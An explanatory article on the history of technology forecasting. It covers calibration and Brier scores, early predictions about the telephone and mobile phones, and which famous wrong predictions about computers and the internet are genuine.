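# Historical forecasts of technology and what they show about predicting machine intelligence

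## What a technology forecast claims and how it is judged

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines and methods people will invent, when, how well they will work and how quickly they will spread. People have done it for more than a century. It became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. Many of the dates that forecasters named have now passed, and comparing their forecasts with what happened provides some of the best evidence on how far to trust today's forecasts, including those of machines that match human intelligence.

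### Four claims in one forecast

In February 1920 the telephone engineer J. J. Carty told an audience in Washington that a worldwide wireless telephone system was "inevitable", that it would arrive within "a comparatively few years", and that it would let people on different continents talk as easily as people in the same town. He said it would also lead to a common language and end war. The Washington Herald reported the speech on its front page in *Wireless Talk Over World Will Bring Universal Peace, Telephone Expert Predicts* (1920).

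Those two sentences hold four separate claims, and they did not fare equally well.

| Claim | Carty's version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: engineers can build it | A world wireless telephone system is "inevitable" | Right, though undersea cables now carry much of the traffic |
| Timing: when it will exist | "A comparatively few years" | Impossible to grade, because he gave no date |
| Use: how many people will use it, and for what | Calls between continents as easy as calls within a town | Right in the end, though he gave no number of users |
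| Effects: what will follow | A common tongue and the end of war | Wrong about war, which returned on a world scale in 1939 |

The National Research Council's definition of a technology forecast covers invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion (how fast use spreads). A performance claim is mostly a claim about timing, since a forecast that computers will reach a given speed means little without a year. The definition leaves out effects on society, which forecasters like Carty often add. People call a technology transformative when they expect it to affect most of an economy or society, as electricity and the steam engine did, so calling it that is a claim about both use and effects.

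Some forecasters recognize the scientific interest of a technology but miss its commercial potential. In 1875 Elisha Gray, a rival of the telephone's inventor Alexander Graham Bell, wrote to his attorney that Bell's talking telegraph was "very interesting scientifically" but had "no commercial value at present". American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* treats the letter as a failure to see the telephone's potential, although a lenient judge might excuse Gray because he wrote "at present". Even a device that works and finds buyers can take decades to spread. According to Elon University's timeline, Bell patented the telephone in 1876, his company's system still had fewer than 600,000 telephones in 1900, and the United States connected its 30 millionth in 1948.

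Each claim also depends on the ones before it. A machine must be built before anyone can use it, and it has few effects until people do. If a forecaster gives each of the four claims an 80% chance of coming true, provided that the earlier ones do, the whole forecast has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with their outcomes and found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technological changes themselves. The dependence of later claims on earlier ones may be part of the reason.

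Forecasts of a technology's effects are also harder to grade. In his own newspaper article, *World-Telephone to Level All Barriers and Bring Common Brotherhood of Man*, Carty predicted that the whole world would come to understand one language, "the language that we Americans talk". English has since spread widely, but most people do not speak it. A judge who gave Carty partial credit would still have to decide whether the telephone contributed much to that spread.

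A claim about timing needs a date, because nobody can ever mark an undated forecast wrong while the day may still be ahead. Carty wrote only "some day" in his article. Bell wrote "the day is coming" to his father on the day of his first success, in a letter that the Library of Congress quotes in *Today in History*. When a forecast does have a date, its horizon is the number of years from when it was made to that date, so a forecast made in 1920 about 1930 has a horizon of ten years.

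Long-range forecasts are also hard to study because they take so long to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts political and economic questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

A forecast with a clear date is still hard to judge if the rest of its wording is vague. One example Muehlhauser collected is a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be judged without settling such questions.

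### Errors in two directions, and overconfidence

An optimistic error is a forecast that a technology would arrive sooner, spread further or do more than it did, and a pessimistic error is the opposite. The terms apply whether or not the outcome was good, so someone who had warned in 1950 that every country would own nuclear weapons by 1980 would have made an optimistic error.

Carty's forecast of world peace was too optimistic, and Gray's dismissal, on the usual reading, was too pessimistic. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, citing the underwater cities and helicopter commutes that never came. He adds that this is not always true, because people underestimated both computers and wireless telephony.

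Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the results justify. It is a separate fault from optimism or pessimism and can accompany either. Suppose that in 1950 one engineer says nobody will ever build a certain machine, and another says somebody will certainly build it within ten years. The machine appears in 1975. The first engineer was too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, but they were equally overconfident, because each gave no chance to what happened. A colleague who gave the machine a 30% chance of arriving by 1960 would have allowed for its arrival in 1975, though nobody could tell from that one case whether 30% was the right number.

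### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate requires a set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability come true, and likewise at every other level. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example using 85 rain forecasts from the United States Weather Bureau. It rained about 7% of the time when the stated probability was below 20%, which is reasonable, but only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more. The high probabilities were overconfident, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

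Calibration alone is a weak test. A person who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. Brier therefore proposed a score that rewards forecasters for being well calibrated and also for telling likely events from unlikely ones. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

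Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability that the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his published scores run from 0 to 2.)

A 90% forecast costs 0.01 if the event happens, since (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast costs 0.25 either way. Because of the squaring, forecasters get their best average score by stating what they actually believe. Take a set of claims of which 70% come true:

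- Someone who gives each claim 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average.
- Someone who gives each claim 90% scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.
- Someone who gives each claim 100% scores 0.30.

The forecaster who said 90% did no better than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time, even though most of her claims came true. Brier warned that a forecaster who gave "only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them would fool only himself.

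Few old technology forecasts come with a probability, so most can't be given a Brier score. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often left out their confidence or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities.

### Hit rates and the difficulty of the claims

A grader can usually work out the hit rate, the share of a set of forecasts that came true. The hit rate is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how confident the forecaster was and how hard the claims were. Getting half the claims right is a bad result for someone who was 90% sure of each one, but a respectable result for someone who was 50% sure.

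Weather forecasters learned this in 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent that spring forecasting for 18 districts, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
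| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Within two months a critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time, without studying any weather records, would have been right in 98.2% of cases, because tornadoes are rare.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Finley knew nothing. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, worked out how someone would have done by scattering the same 100 tornado forecasts at random. About two would have been correct, and Finley got 28. He had real skill, and 96.6% is no measure of it. (Meteorologists themselves use "hit rate" for something else, the share of actual events that somebody had forecast, as the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines it. For Finley's tornadoes that is 28 of 51, or 55%.)

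The Brier score has the same problem. A person who gave every district a 2% chance of a tornado, every time, would have scored about 0.02, which looks excellent. A score or a hit rate is informative when it can be compared with something else, such as the result of a simple rule or of a poll of educated people at the time. Muehlhauser reports that such a comparison is often impossible for old long-range forecasts. Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by making safe claims, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

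Finley had to make a forecast for every district in every period, so his table also includes the 23 tornadoes he failed to predict. Collections of technology forecasts are less complete because forecasters choose their own subjects. A writer in 1920 who never thought of a technology that later mattered left no forecast to mark wrong. Someone grading old books and reports can fill in only the top row of the table, for developments that were predicted, and add any explicit statements that something would never happen. A group of forecasters can therefore have a high hit rate and still have missed the most important development of their time. Optimistic errors are also easier to find than pessimistic ones, many of which consist of never mentioning a technology.

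Users of forecasts care about more than accuracy. Stephenson notes that a tornado nobody forecast generally does more damage than a false alarm. A forecaster may therefore sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tornado. The National Research Council counts a forecast as successful if the decisions people base on it turn out better than those they would have made without it. This is a fair test for a planner, but it is hard to apply to old predictions unless someone recorded who acted on them and how.

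### Reference classes

A forecaster can estimate how likely a claim is to be true by looking at how similar cases turned out. The past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to use are called a reference class. The choice is easy for Finley's tornadoes. There were 51 in 2,803 district-periods, a base rate of 1.8%.

For a new technology, people can disagree about which reference class to use, and their choice can change how likely a forecast seems. Someone who heard Carty in 1920 might have felt confident about his world telephone after comparing it with earlier extensions of the network, such as the line across the American continent that opened in 1915. The same listener might have doubted him after considering earlier inventions that people had expected to end war. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the first helps judge whether the telephone could be built and the second whether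 it would end war, which is a good reason to choose a reference class for each claim separately.

It is harder to decide how broad the class of comparable forecasts should be. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts in one collection were correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields. A forecaster who classes a new machine as computing will therefore start from a much higher success rate than one who classes it as technology in general.

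The National Research Council describes a procedure, developed by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, that limits the temptation to pick a convenient comparison. At least five experts list as many past cases as they can and rate how similar each one is to the case being forecast. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule set in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the case rated most similar. The administrator cannot change the rule after seeing the result, but even the most similar case may not be very similar.

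## The telephone: forecasts of who would use it and for what

On 10 March 1876, Bell's assistant Thomas Watson heard Bell's voice come through a wire from another room. This showed that a telephone could be built, but nobody yet knew who would want one. Over the next few years the president of a telegraph company, a British official and Bell himself each made a prediction, which can now be checked against a century of telephone use.

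### What Bell expected

Bell made his first forecast the same day, in the letter to his father, which Nautilus' *This Is a Great Day with Me* (2024) prints in full. He expected wires to run into houses "just like water or gas", and friends to "converse with each other without leaving home". He had little reason for such confidence, because the apparatus carried speech in only one direction at a time and carried it poorly. When Watson read aloud from a book, Bell caught only a word here and there.

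His comparison with water and gas implied that households would pay a company for a connection to a shared system. The first telephone customers, however, could each call only one place, such as a merchant's warehouse. According to History of Computer Communications' *Alexander Graham Bell and Bell Telephone Co*, Bell's partners began leasing telephones in pairs in May 1877, at $20 a year for individuals and $40 for businesses, and left customers to string the wire between the two telephones.

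The telephone exchange removed that limit. Each subscriber had a wire to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* dates the first commercial switchboard to 28 January 1878, in New Haven, Connecticut. It served 21 telephones, which an operator could connect in 210 different pairs (21 × 20 ÷ 2). Leased in pairs, the same telephones would have allowed only ten connections. Each new subscriber also gave the existing ones another person to call.

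Bell described a national version of this system in a letter from London, written to attract British investors. He believed that "wires will unite the head offices of the Telephone Company in different cities", letting people in distant parts of the country talk to each other. History of Computer Communications dates the letter to the autumn of 1877, but other accounts date it to 1878. The date affects how much foresight to credit him with, because the New Haven exchange opened in January 1878. Before then, no company sold such a service, although Edwin Holmes had tried out a simple switch in Boston in May 1877. If Bell wrote after the exchange opened, he was extending to a whole country an arrangement that one town already had.

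Without a dated source, the popular saying that Bell predicted every town would one day have a telephone is not evidence of what he expected. The line does not appear in his letter to his father, where he made a far larger forecast than one telephone per town. Similar words, about a telephone device "in every city", appear in a supposed Western Union memo that somebody invented long afterwards.

Bell and his partners also needed money. Bell and Watson lectured in 1877 partly to find investors, and got plenty of newspaper coverage but no funds. Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's father-in-law and the head of the business, wrote in the *Report from Gardiner Greene Hubbard to the Stockholders and Directors* (1879) that the original association's "only capital" had been its patents. A forecast in a prospectus usually deserves skepticism, but Bell had already told his father much the same thing in private,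 which suggests that he believed it.

Bell's success is harder to interpret as evidence about forecasting, because he and his partners could help make the forecast come true. In the London letter he urged the company to plan all its arrangements with the "grand system" in mind. When Hubbard licensed a separate company for New England in February 1878, the agreement committed both sides to cooperate on lines connecting the region with the rest of the country. Many other inventors must have written hopeful letters about devices now forgotten, and a fair test of inventors' forecasts would have to include those letters.

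### How many telephones Americans had

Bell gave no date, so whether he was right depends on the year chosen to check his forecast. The table shows the number of telephones divided by the approximate population of the United States. The 1877 figure comes from Farley, the 1915 figure from *The Story In The Telephone* and the others from Elon University.

| Year | Telephones in the United States | Population | Telephones per 100 people |
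|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1877 | 3,000 (Bell's company) | 47 million | Less than 0.01 |
| About 1880 | Almost 49,000 | 50 million | 0.1 |
| 1900 | Nearly 600,000 (Bell's company) | 76 million | 0.8 |
| 1910 | 5.8 million (Bell's company) | 92 million | 6 |
| 1915 | 10 million | 100 million | 10 |
| 1948 | 30 million | 147 million | 20 |
| 1980 | More than 175 million lines | 227 million | 77 |

The figures for Bell's company leave out its competitors' telephones, so the national totals for 1900 and 1910 were higher. Even so, the telephone in 1900 was still far from resembling the water supply. In 1915, almost forty years after Bell's letter, the average American household had between four and five people, so ten telephones per 100 people could have reached fewer than half of all homes even if none had been in offices. By 1980 his forecast had clearly come true.

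If Bell had written "within twenty years", he would have been far too optimistic. Investors in 1877 needed to know about the next ten or twenty years, and his forecast did not help them with that.

### Preece and the messenger boys

William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, appears in many collections of foolish predictions. Digital Trends' *Top 10 bad tech predictions* gives a version dated 1878, in which he says that the Americans need the telephone but "we do not", because "we have plenty of messenger boys".

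Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) gives a transcript of what Preece told a committee of the House of Commons on 2 May 1879. The committee was investigating electric lighting, as its terms of appointment in Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* confirm, and the telephone came up in passing. A questioner asked whether the public would largely adopt it, and Preece replied, "I think not." The questioner then asked whether the telephone would fail to become as established in Britain as it already was in America. Preece said he suspected the American reports were "a little exaggerated". He added that conditions in America made such instruments more necessary than in Britain, which had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind".

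Preece was making an economic argument, though the popular version makes his answer sound like snobbery by leaving out the question. He reasoned that a telephone competes with a boy carrying a note, so people would want fewer telephones where boys were cheap to hire. In 1879 a boy could deliver a note to any address in town, while a telephone reached only the few people who had one. Preece also had some reason to doubt the reports from America, which at about that time had roughly one telephone for every thousand people.

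Preece's mistake was to apply this argument to the future. Unlike a messenger, a telephone becomes more useful as more people get one. Messengers would also lose their main advantage if wages rose. Preece would have needed to ask how many subscribers a town must have before calling was better than sending a note, and whether British towns were likely to reach that number. He may also have had little wish to ask, since his employer, the Post Office, ran the country's telegraphs. American Heritage reports that Post Office officials had already turned down the chance to buy Bell's English patent.

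### What Western Union refused

Late in 1876 Bell and his associates offered their patents to Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, for $100,000. Western Union's refusal is the best-known rejection of the telephone, and American Heritage describes it as the worst decision in American business history. The company's president, William Orton, supposedly asked what use it could make of "an electrical toy". Many accounts add that a committee, in an internal report, called the idea of putting telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it".

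The committee's report is a fabrication. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by the telephone historian Phil Lapsley, traces the report's first appearance in print to a 1968 engineering journal. The engineer who published it had combined two versions that were circulating around Boston. A search of newspapers from 1876 to 1900, and of other documents up to 1950, found no trace of it. Accounts of the report also often say that the committee wrote to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but Depew was a railroad lawyer who joined the company's board only in 1881 and never ran it.

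The offer probably did happen, but the evidence for its details dates from decades later. Wondermark attributes the $100,000 figure to Watson's recollections in 1915, almost forty years later. Depew's story is better attested, though he too told it as an old man. In his 1924 memoir he wrote that Hubbard had offered him a one-sixth share for $10,000, which would value the whole invention at $60,000. Depew asked Orton for advice, and Orton told him that the telephone was a toy, and that if it had any value, Western Union already owned an earlier patent from Elisha Gray that would make Bell's worthless. When Depew wavered, Orton came to his house that evening to talk him out of it again.

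Orton's two claims don't fit together well, because a man convinced that the telephone was only a toy would hardly need to plan how to take it from its inventor. Wondermark gives a more plausible account of his motives. Orton disliked Hubbard, who had brought an antitrust suit against Western Union and lobbied Congress to set up a competing telegraph service. Orton also believed that he could get a telephone without paying Hubbard. Western Union bought up competing patents and hired Thomas Edison to improve on Bell's design. In December 1877, about a year after the refusal, it formed its own telephone company. According to Farley, it opened the first exchange in a large city, in San Francisco, the following February.

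Western Union therefore recognized the telephone's value early enough to become Bell's main competitor. But the telephone looked like a poor product for the company's existing customers. Orton had made the company profitable by concentrating on short commercial messages, such as orders to buy and sell stocks. Its engineers could send four telegraph messages along one wire at the same time, while a telephone needed a wire to itself and worked over short distances. History of Computer Communications adds that Western Union's executives thought businessmen would want a written record of what they had agreed. If Orton made a forecasting error, it was probably the narrower one of not imagining the people who would use a telephone but had never sent many telegrams.

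People still repeat the invented memo partly because its lesson is convenient. Quartz, which quotes a different version as genuine, concludes that the company's technical objections were right in 1876 but that it wrongly assumed the limitations were permanent. The lesson is good general advice, but it fits Orton poorly, since he was paying Edison to remove those limitations.

Some people who expected the telephone to spread still doubted that it was a good business. In 1878 Theodore Vail left a senior post in the American mail service to manage Bell's company. In a letter that American Heritage quotes, an assistant postmaster general told him that he was throwing away his career, and predicted that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies. The official seems to have meant the prediction as a warning about a craze.

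### Pool's collection of telephone forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a communications researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked well beyond these famous cases in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), collecting early predictions about the telephone and examining why some had turned out well and others had not. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani (2002) later applied his approach to 244 statements about the internet that the American press published between 1993 and 1995.

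They report that most of the predictions Pool collected were about when the telephone would be available, what people might use it for, its side effects, how it would interact with other technologies, and whether it would help to meet social goals. Many writers had an opinion on how the telephone would affect society, but Pool found little analysis of the market, and few writers had worked out how many people would pay for one.

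Elon University lists many predicted effects of the telephone. People correctly predicted that it would help doctors, police and fire crews, but wrongly predicted that it would bring world peace. Most of the other predictions are harder to judge. Some people expected the telephone to help criminals and others expected it to defeat crime, and a generous judge could accept much of both, because criminals and police can both use it. The boldest claims, that it would end crime, came from journalists and reformers, not from the people building the telephone system or experts in law enforcement.

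Privacy is a similar case, because forecasters could claim to be right whether they had predicted that the telephone would protect it or invade it. Early subscribers often shared a line with several other families, who could listen in, as could the operators. But people could now discuss private business without putting it in writing, and a call could replace an unexpected visit from a relative. Elon University concludes that the telephone both protected privacy and invaded it.

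Pool thought the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. The telephone exchange shows why this might help. An engineer in 1877 could see that a switch would connect any two subscribers. They would also have had to think about customers to realize that the company would now be selling each subscriber access to all the others. History of Computer Communications puts the yearly cost to a business at roughly $100 once it had to pay for a share of the switch, compared with $40 for a pair of telephones on a private wire. A forecaster who looked only at the price would have expected demand to fall, but the exchange was an immediate success.

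Orton does not fit Pool's explanation well. He knew the telegraph business as well as anybody in America, and Depew considered him the country's best-informed electrical expert. He had both kinds of knowledge and still underestimated the telephone, or at least the danger from Bell. Perhaps knowing a market well helps only if the new product will serve the same customers. Bell and Hubbard thought about customers who did not exist yet. They could also recruit those customers themselves, so their success is weak evidence that other people with the same knowledge would have forecast equally well.

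Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough either. Book and Frontani describe a test in which high school seniors were as likely as academics and industry experts to predict correctly whether a technology would succeed. That result fits Pool's explanation if each expert knew only one side of the problem, but it could also mean that nobody can predict demand very well.

Pool also noticed that people stopped making visionary predictions about the telephone once a significant number of homes had one. The predictions he collected therefore come mostly from the years when forecasters had the least evidence of how people would use the telephone. He was forgiving of the forecasters. In a passage that American Heritage quotes, he warned that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future.

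### Concerts by wire

Some of the early forecasters' most reasonable ideas about how the telephone would be used led nowhere. Many people in the 1870s and 1880s saw it as a way to send one performance to a large audience, and Bell encouraged the idea. American Heritage recounts that he impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the line, and that in the first transmission from Boston to New York an organist played "Yankee Doodle" to an audience in New York. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people at home choosing from the entertainments on offer in every city in the world.

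In 1893 Theodore Puskas built a business on this idea, starting a telephone newspaper in Hungary that eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. They could hear news, stock prices and reports from parliament during the day, and plays, concerts and lectures in the evening. Subscribers who were going out could connect the receiver to a phonograph that would start recording at the first sound.

The telephone broadcasting service worked and people paid for it, so someone assessing it in 1900 could reasonably have expected more of the same. Then radio made it possible to reach any number of listeners without running a wire to each. Telephone broadcasting survived only in small services, such as recorded weather reports and a New York line that offered callers sympathy, which has since closed.

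The people who predicted concerts by wire were right that families would want entertainment at home but wrong about which technology would deliver it. In a 1912 article that Elon University quotes, S. C. Gilfillan reduced the risk of this mistake by naming two possible routes to a "home theatre": talking pictures and an "electric vision apparatus with telephone". He said either could bring performances to millions of people, so his forecast could come true even if one of them failed. He expected a home theatre in every home by 1930, which was too early.

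Preece and the enthusiasts for telephone concerts both judged the telephone against the alternatives of their own time. Preece underestimated its use because he compared it with messengers and gave too little weight to how much it would improve, while the enthusiasts overestimated the demand for concerts because they compared them with a trip to the theatre and did not allow for a better competitor. A forecast of use depends on the alternatives people will have, which are as hard to predict as the technology itself.

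Few people expected the telephone to be used for ordinary calls between subscribers. In 1877 Bell's own company was leasing private lines to customers who already knew whom they wanted to talk to. Paying to be within reach of thousands of strangers made little sense until exchanges existed. Kate Field, a journalist who knew Bell, went much further in 1878, predicting that two people hundreds of miles apart would see each other while they talked. She was right, but her readers did not live to make such a call.

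### The mobile telephone

Engineers had thought about wireless telephones long before anybody could sell one. Carty called them "one of the interesting possibilities" in an 1891 column that Elon University quotes. Demand became an urgent question around 1980, when AT&T, the successor to Bell's company, had to decide how much to invest in mobile service.

According to a widely repeated story, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American cell phone users by 2000. People usually tell the story without producing the study, and some versions apply the number to the whole world, so it is best treated as hearsay. The growth of the market is much better documented. Elon University reports 25 million cellular subscribers by 1995, already about 28 times the supposed forecast for 2000. The forecast is usually compared with a figure of more than 100 million users in 2000, which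 would make it too low by a factor of more than 100.

In that telling, the consultants asked how many people would want the mobile telephones of the day, which were heavy and expensive and worked in few places. Whether or not McKinsey did this, the method could produce such a large error. If 1% of households would buy a mobile telephone at $3,000 and 60% would buy one at $100, a survey taken when the price was $3,000 would correctly find that 1% would buy. If the price then fell to $100, a forecast based on that survey would be too low by a factor of sixty, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

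The product can change as well as the price. A telephone that works only inside a car in a few cities is useful to some salesmen and builders, but one that fits in a pocket and works almost everywhere appeals to people who would never have considered a car phone. A study of existing customers will tend to miss these people, just as a study of Western Union's customers in 1876 would have missed most of the families who eventually had a telephone at home.

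The mobile telephone was easier to forecast than Bell's in one respect. The first subscribers in New Haven could call only twenty other telephones, and nobody could be sure that more people would join. A mobile telephone connected to the ordinary network could call any existing telephone in the country from its first day, and by 1980 there were more than 175 million lines. AT&T also knew from a century of experience that people would pay to talk by telephone. But it still had to estimate how small and cheap mobile telephones would be in 2000, and it could not learn that by asking people in 1980 whether they wanted the ones already on sale.

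## Which famous wrong predictions are real, and what a list of them can show

Preece's messenger boys and the invented Western Union memo often appear in articles on the worst technology predictions, alongside a few sayings about computers and the internet. Researchers have looked for the origins of many of these sayings. The table gives a verdict on seven. "Unsupported" means that nobody has found good evidence that the supposed speaker said it.

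| Prediction | Usual attribution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Everything that can be invented has been invented" | Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, 1899 | Unsupported; he wrote the opposite |
| There is a world market for "maybe five computers" | Thomas Watson, head of IBM, 1943 | Unsupported; possibly a garbled remark from 1953 |
| "640K ought to be enough for anybody" | Bill Gates of Microsoft, 1981 | Unsupported in this wording; he later said something milder |
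| Nobody has a reason to keep a computer at home | Ken Olsen, head of Digital Equipment Corporation, 1977 | Probably authentic, but stripped of context |
| The internet will "catastrophically collapse" in 1996 | Robert Metcalfe, inventor of Ethernet, 1995 | Authentic |
| "No online database will replace your daily newspaper" | Clifford Stoll, astronomer and writer, 1995 | Authentic |
| By 2005 the internet will have mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine | Paul Krugman, economist, 1998 | Authentic |

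### Duell, Watson and Gates

Duell supposedly urged President McKinley to abolish the Patent Office because nothing was left to invent. In *A Patently False Patent Myth*, Samuel Sass (1989) checked the story against Duell's report for 1899 and found that Duell was asking Congress to improve the patent system and help inventors. Duell also reported that the number of patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899. In a 1902 statement quoted in Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, Duell said he expected the new century's inventions to make all earlier ones look "totally insignificant".

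The saying may have started as a joke. Conversable Economist's *Technological pessimism and too good to check quotations* (2012) reports that the comic magazine Punch apparently printed the same words in 1899, in an imagined conversation set in the future. Sass mentions an older possible source for the general idea. In 1843 Henry Ellsworth, another head of the Patent Office, wrote that the pace of progress seemed to foretell a time "when human improvement must end". He meant this as a rhetorical flourish, and went on to list fields in which he expected more patents.

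Sass also found out how the Duell version spread. In 1985 the TRW Corporation printed it in full-page magazine advertisements. When Sass asked for the source, the company sent him the titles of two books. *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), by Chris Morgan and David Langford, gave no source. *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, cited *Facts and Fallacies*.

*Facts and Fallacies* is also the earliest known source for the Watson quotation, according to *Our Daily Bleg* by Fred Shapiro, who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*. Shapiro found no record of the quotation from the 38 years between the supposed remark and the book. IBM says the quotation arose when somebody misunderstood what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders in April 1953. He said the company had shown plans for one model, the IBM 701, to about 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and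 had received 18.

The explanation comes from IBM, which has an interest in it, but other evidence also suggests that demand surprised the company. History of Computer Communications reports that when rising costs forced IBM to double the machine's monthly rent in 1952, Watson Jr. was amazed that customers still paid. If IBM is right, it did underestimate demand, expecting fewer than a third of the orders it got, but this error is much smaller than the one in the legend. The popular version may not be a forecast at all, since a claim that there "is" a market for five computers gives no date and could describe demand in 1943.

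The Gates quotation concerns the 640 kilobytes of memory that programs could use on the first IBM personal computer. Shapiro (2010), in *Quote*, a post to a mailing list for language scholars, traced its wording through the trade magazine InfoWorld. In 1985 an editorial quoted Gates, without giving a source, as saying that "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". By 1990 this admission about what Microsoft's engineers had once assumed had become a confident pronouncement in the magazine, "640K ought to be enough for anyone".

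Gates denies saying that 640K of memory ought to be enough for everyone. Channel Daily News quotes him as saying that he had pushed for more memory and that nobody in computing would call any amount enough for all time. But he did describe a similar misjudgement in a recorded talk in 1989. *Did Bill Gates say 640K ought to be enough for everyone* quotes him recalling that in 1981 he felt the limit gave users "enough freedom for 10 years". Unlike the famous version, that forecast covered a set period, and it was sensible because the limit was ten times higher than that of earlier machines.

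Lists of such quotations are easy to find. One conference slide, USENIX's *Who said that?*, includes those attributed to Watson, Olsen, Gates and Duell. Ed Bott's *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005) reports that Kevin Maney, a biographer of the elder Watson, checked about half a dozen of the technology industry's favourite quotations for USA Today and found only one to be genuine. The fact-checking site Snopes suggests that people enjoy these stories because they make successful people seem merely lucky.

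### What Olsen meant

Olsen's company, DEC, made minicomputers, which were smaller than IBM's large machines and could be used by several people at once. In 1977 he supposedly told a meeting of the World Future Society that "there is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home." Many accounts add that Time magazine printed the remark that year, but Shapiro could not find it there or in any other document from the period.

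O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the version of Olsen's remark in *The Experts Speak* to a 1982 interview with David Ahl, who had once proposed that DEC sell a personal computer. Ahl recalled that Olsen told a meeting about the proposal that he saw no reason for anyone to want a computer at home, and that he, Ahl, knew then that the plan would fail. Ahl was in a position to know Olsen's views, but he had a reason to remember them unkindly.

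In 2000 Olsen told Edgar Schein, who was writing a history of DEC, that the usual reading of his remark was "ridiculous". Olsen had kept computers at home almost from the start, and his wife played Scrabble on them. He said he had been objecting to the idea of a computer running every detail of a household, so that someone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to report it to the machine that planned the meals. Snopes accepts this explanation. It fits the science fiction of the period, but Olsen gave it more than twenty years later and had good reason to prefer it.

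Even by Olsen's own account, he was predicting what people would want, and his prediction has been fairly accurate. Many households now own computer-controlled thermostats and lights, but few let a computer plan their meals and track their snacks.

O'Toole also found a remark that would be more damaging if accurate. Business Week apparently quoted Olsen in 1983 as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because office workers wanted to share files and a personal computer served only one person. O'Toole had seen only a search result and warned that somebody should check the printed page. Olsen was right that offices needed to share files, but they soon did so by networking personal computers.

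Danny Hillis, chief scientist of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, also doubted the home computer. In 1994 he told Wired that owning one was "kind of like having your own home electric generator". According to Elon University, which has the interview in its collection, he argued that people want their data wherever they are, such as in the office or on an airplane. He was right about the data, and people now keep much of it on distant servers, but they still own home computers.

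### What Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman wrote

Newsweek published Stoll's article on 27 February 1995 under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" He had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker, according to Poynter (2015). He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. According to Quartz, he argued that online shops had no salespeople and no secure way to take payment, and that buyers wanted to handle the goods. Amazon opened as an online bookstore that July.

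When a blog revived Stoll's article in 2010, The Next Web's *Newsweek in 1995* (2010) shared it under the title "Why the Internet will Fail". According to Elon University, Stoll's actual subtitle was that cyberspace "isn't and never will be nirvana". In a comment reproduced in Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*, he admitted that he had been wrong and explained that he had been writing against commentators who thought the internet would solve everybody's problems.

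Some of the article has held up. Stoll complained that the internet was full of unedited data and that when almost everyone shouts, few listen. Quartz credits his warning about unreliable information, but says he was wrong to claim that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher. This seems harsh, because schools still employ teachers and Quartz itself says online learning did not replace classrooms.

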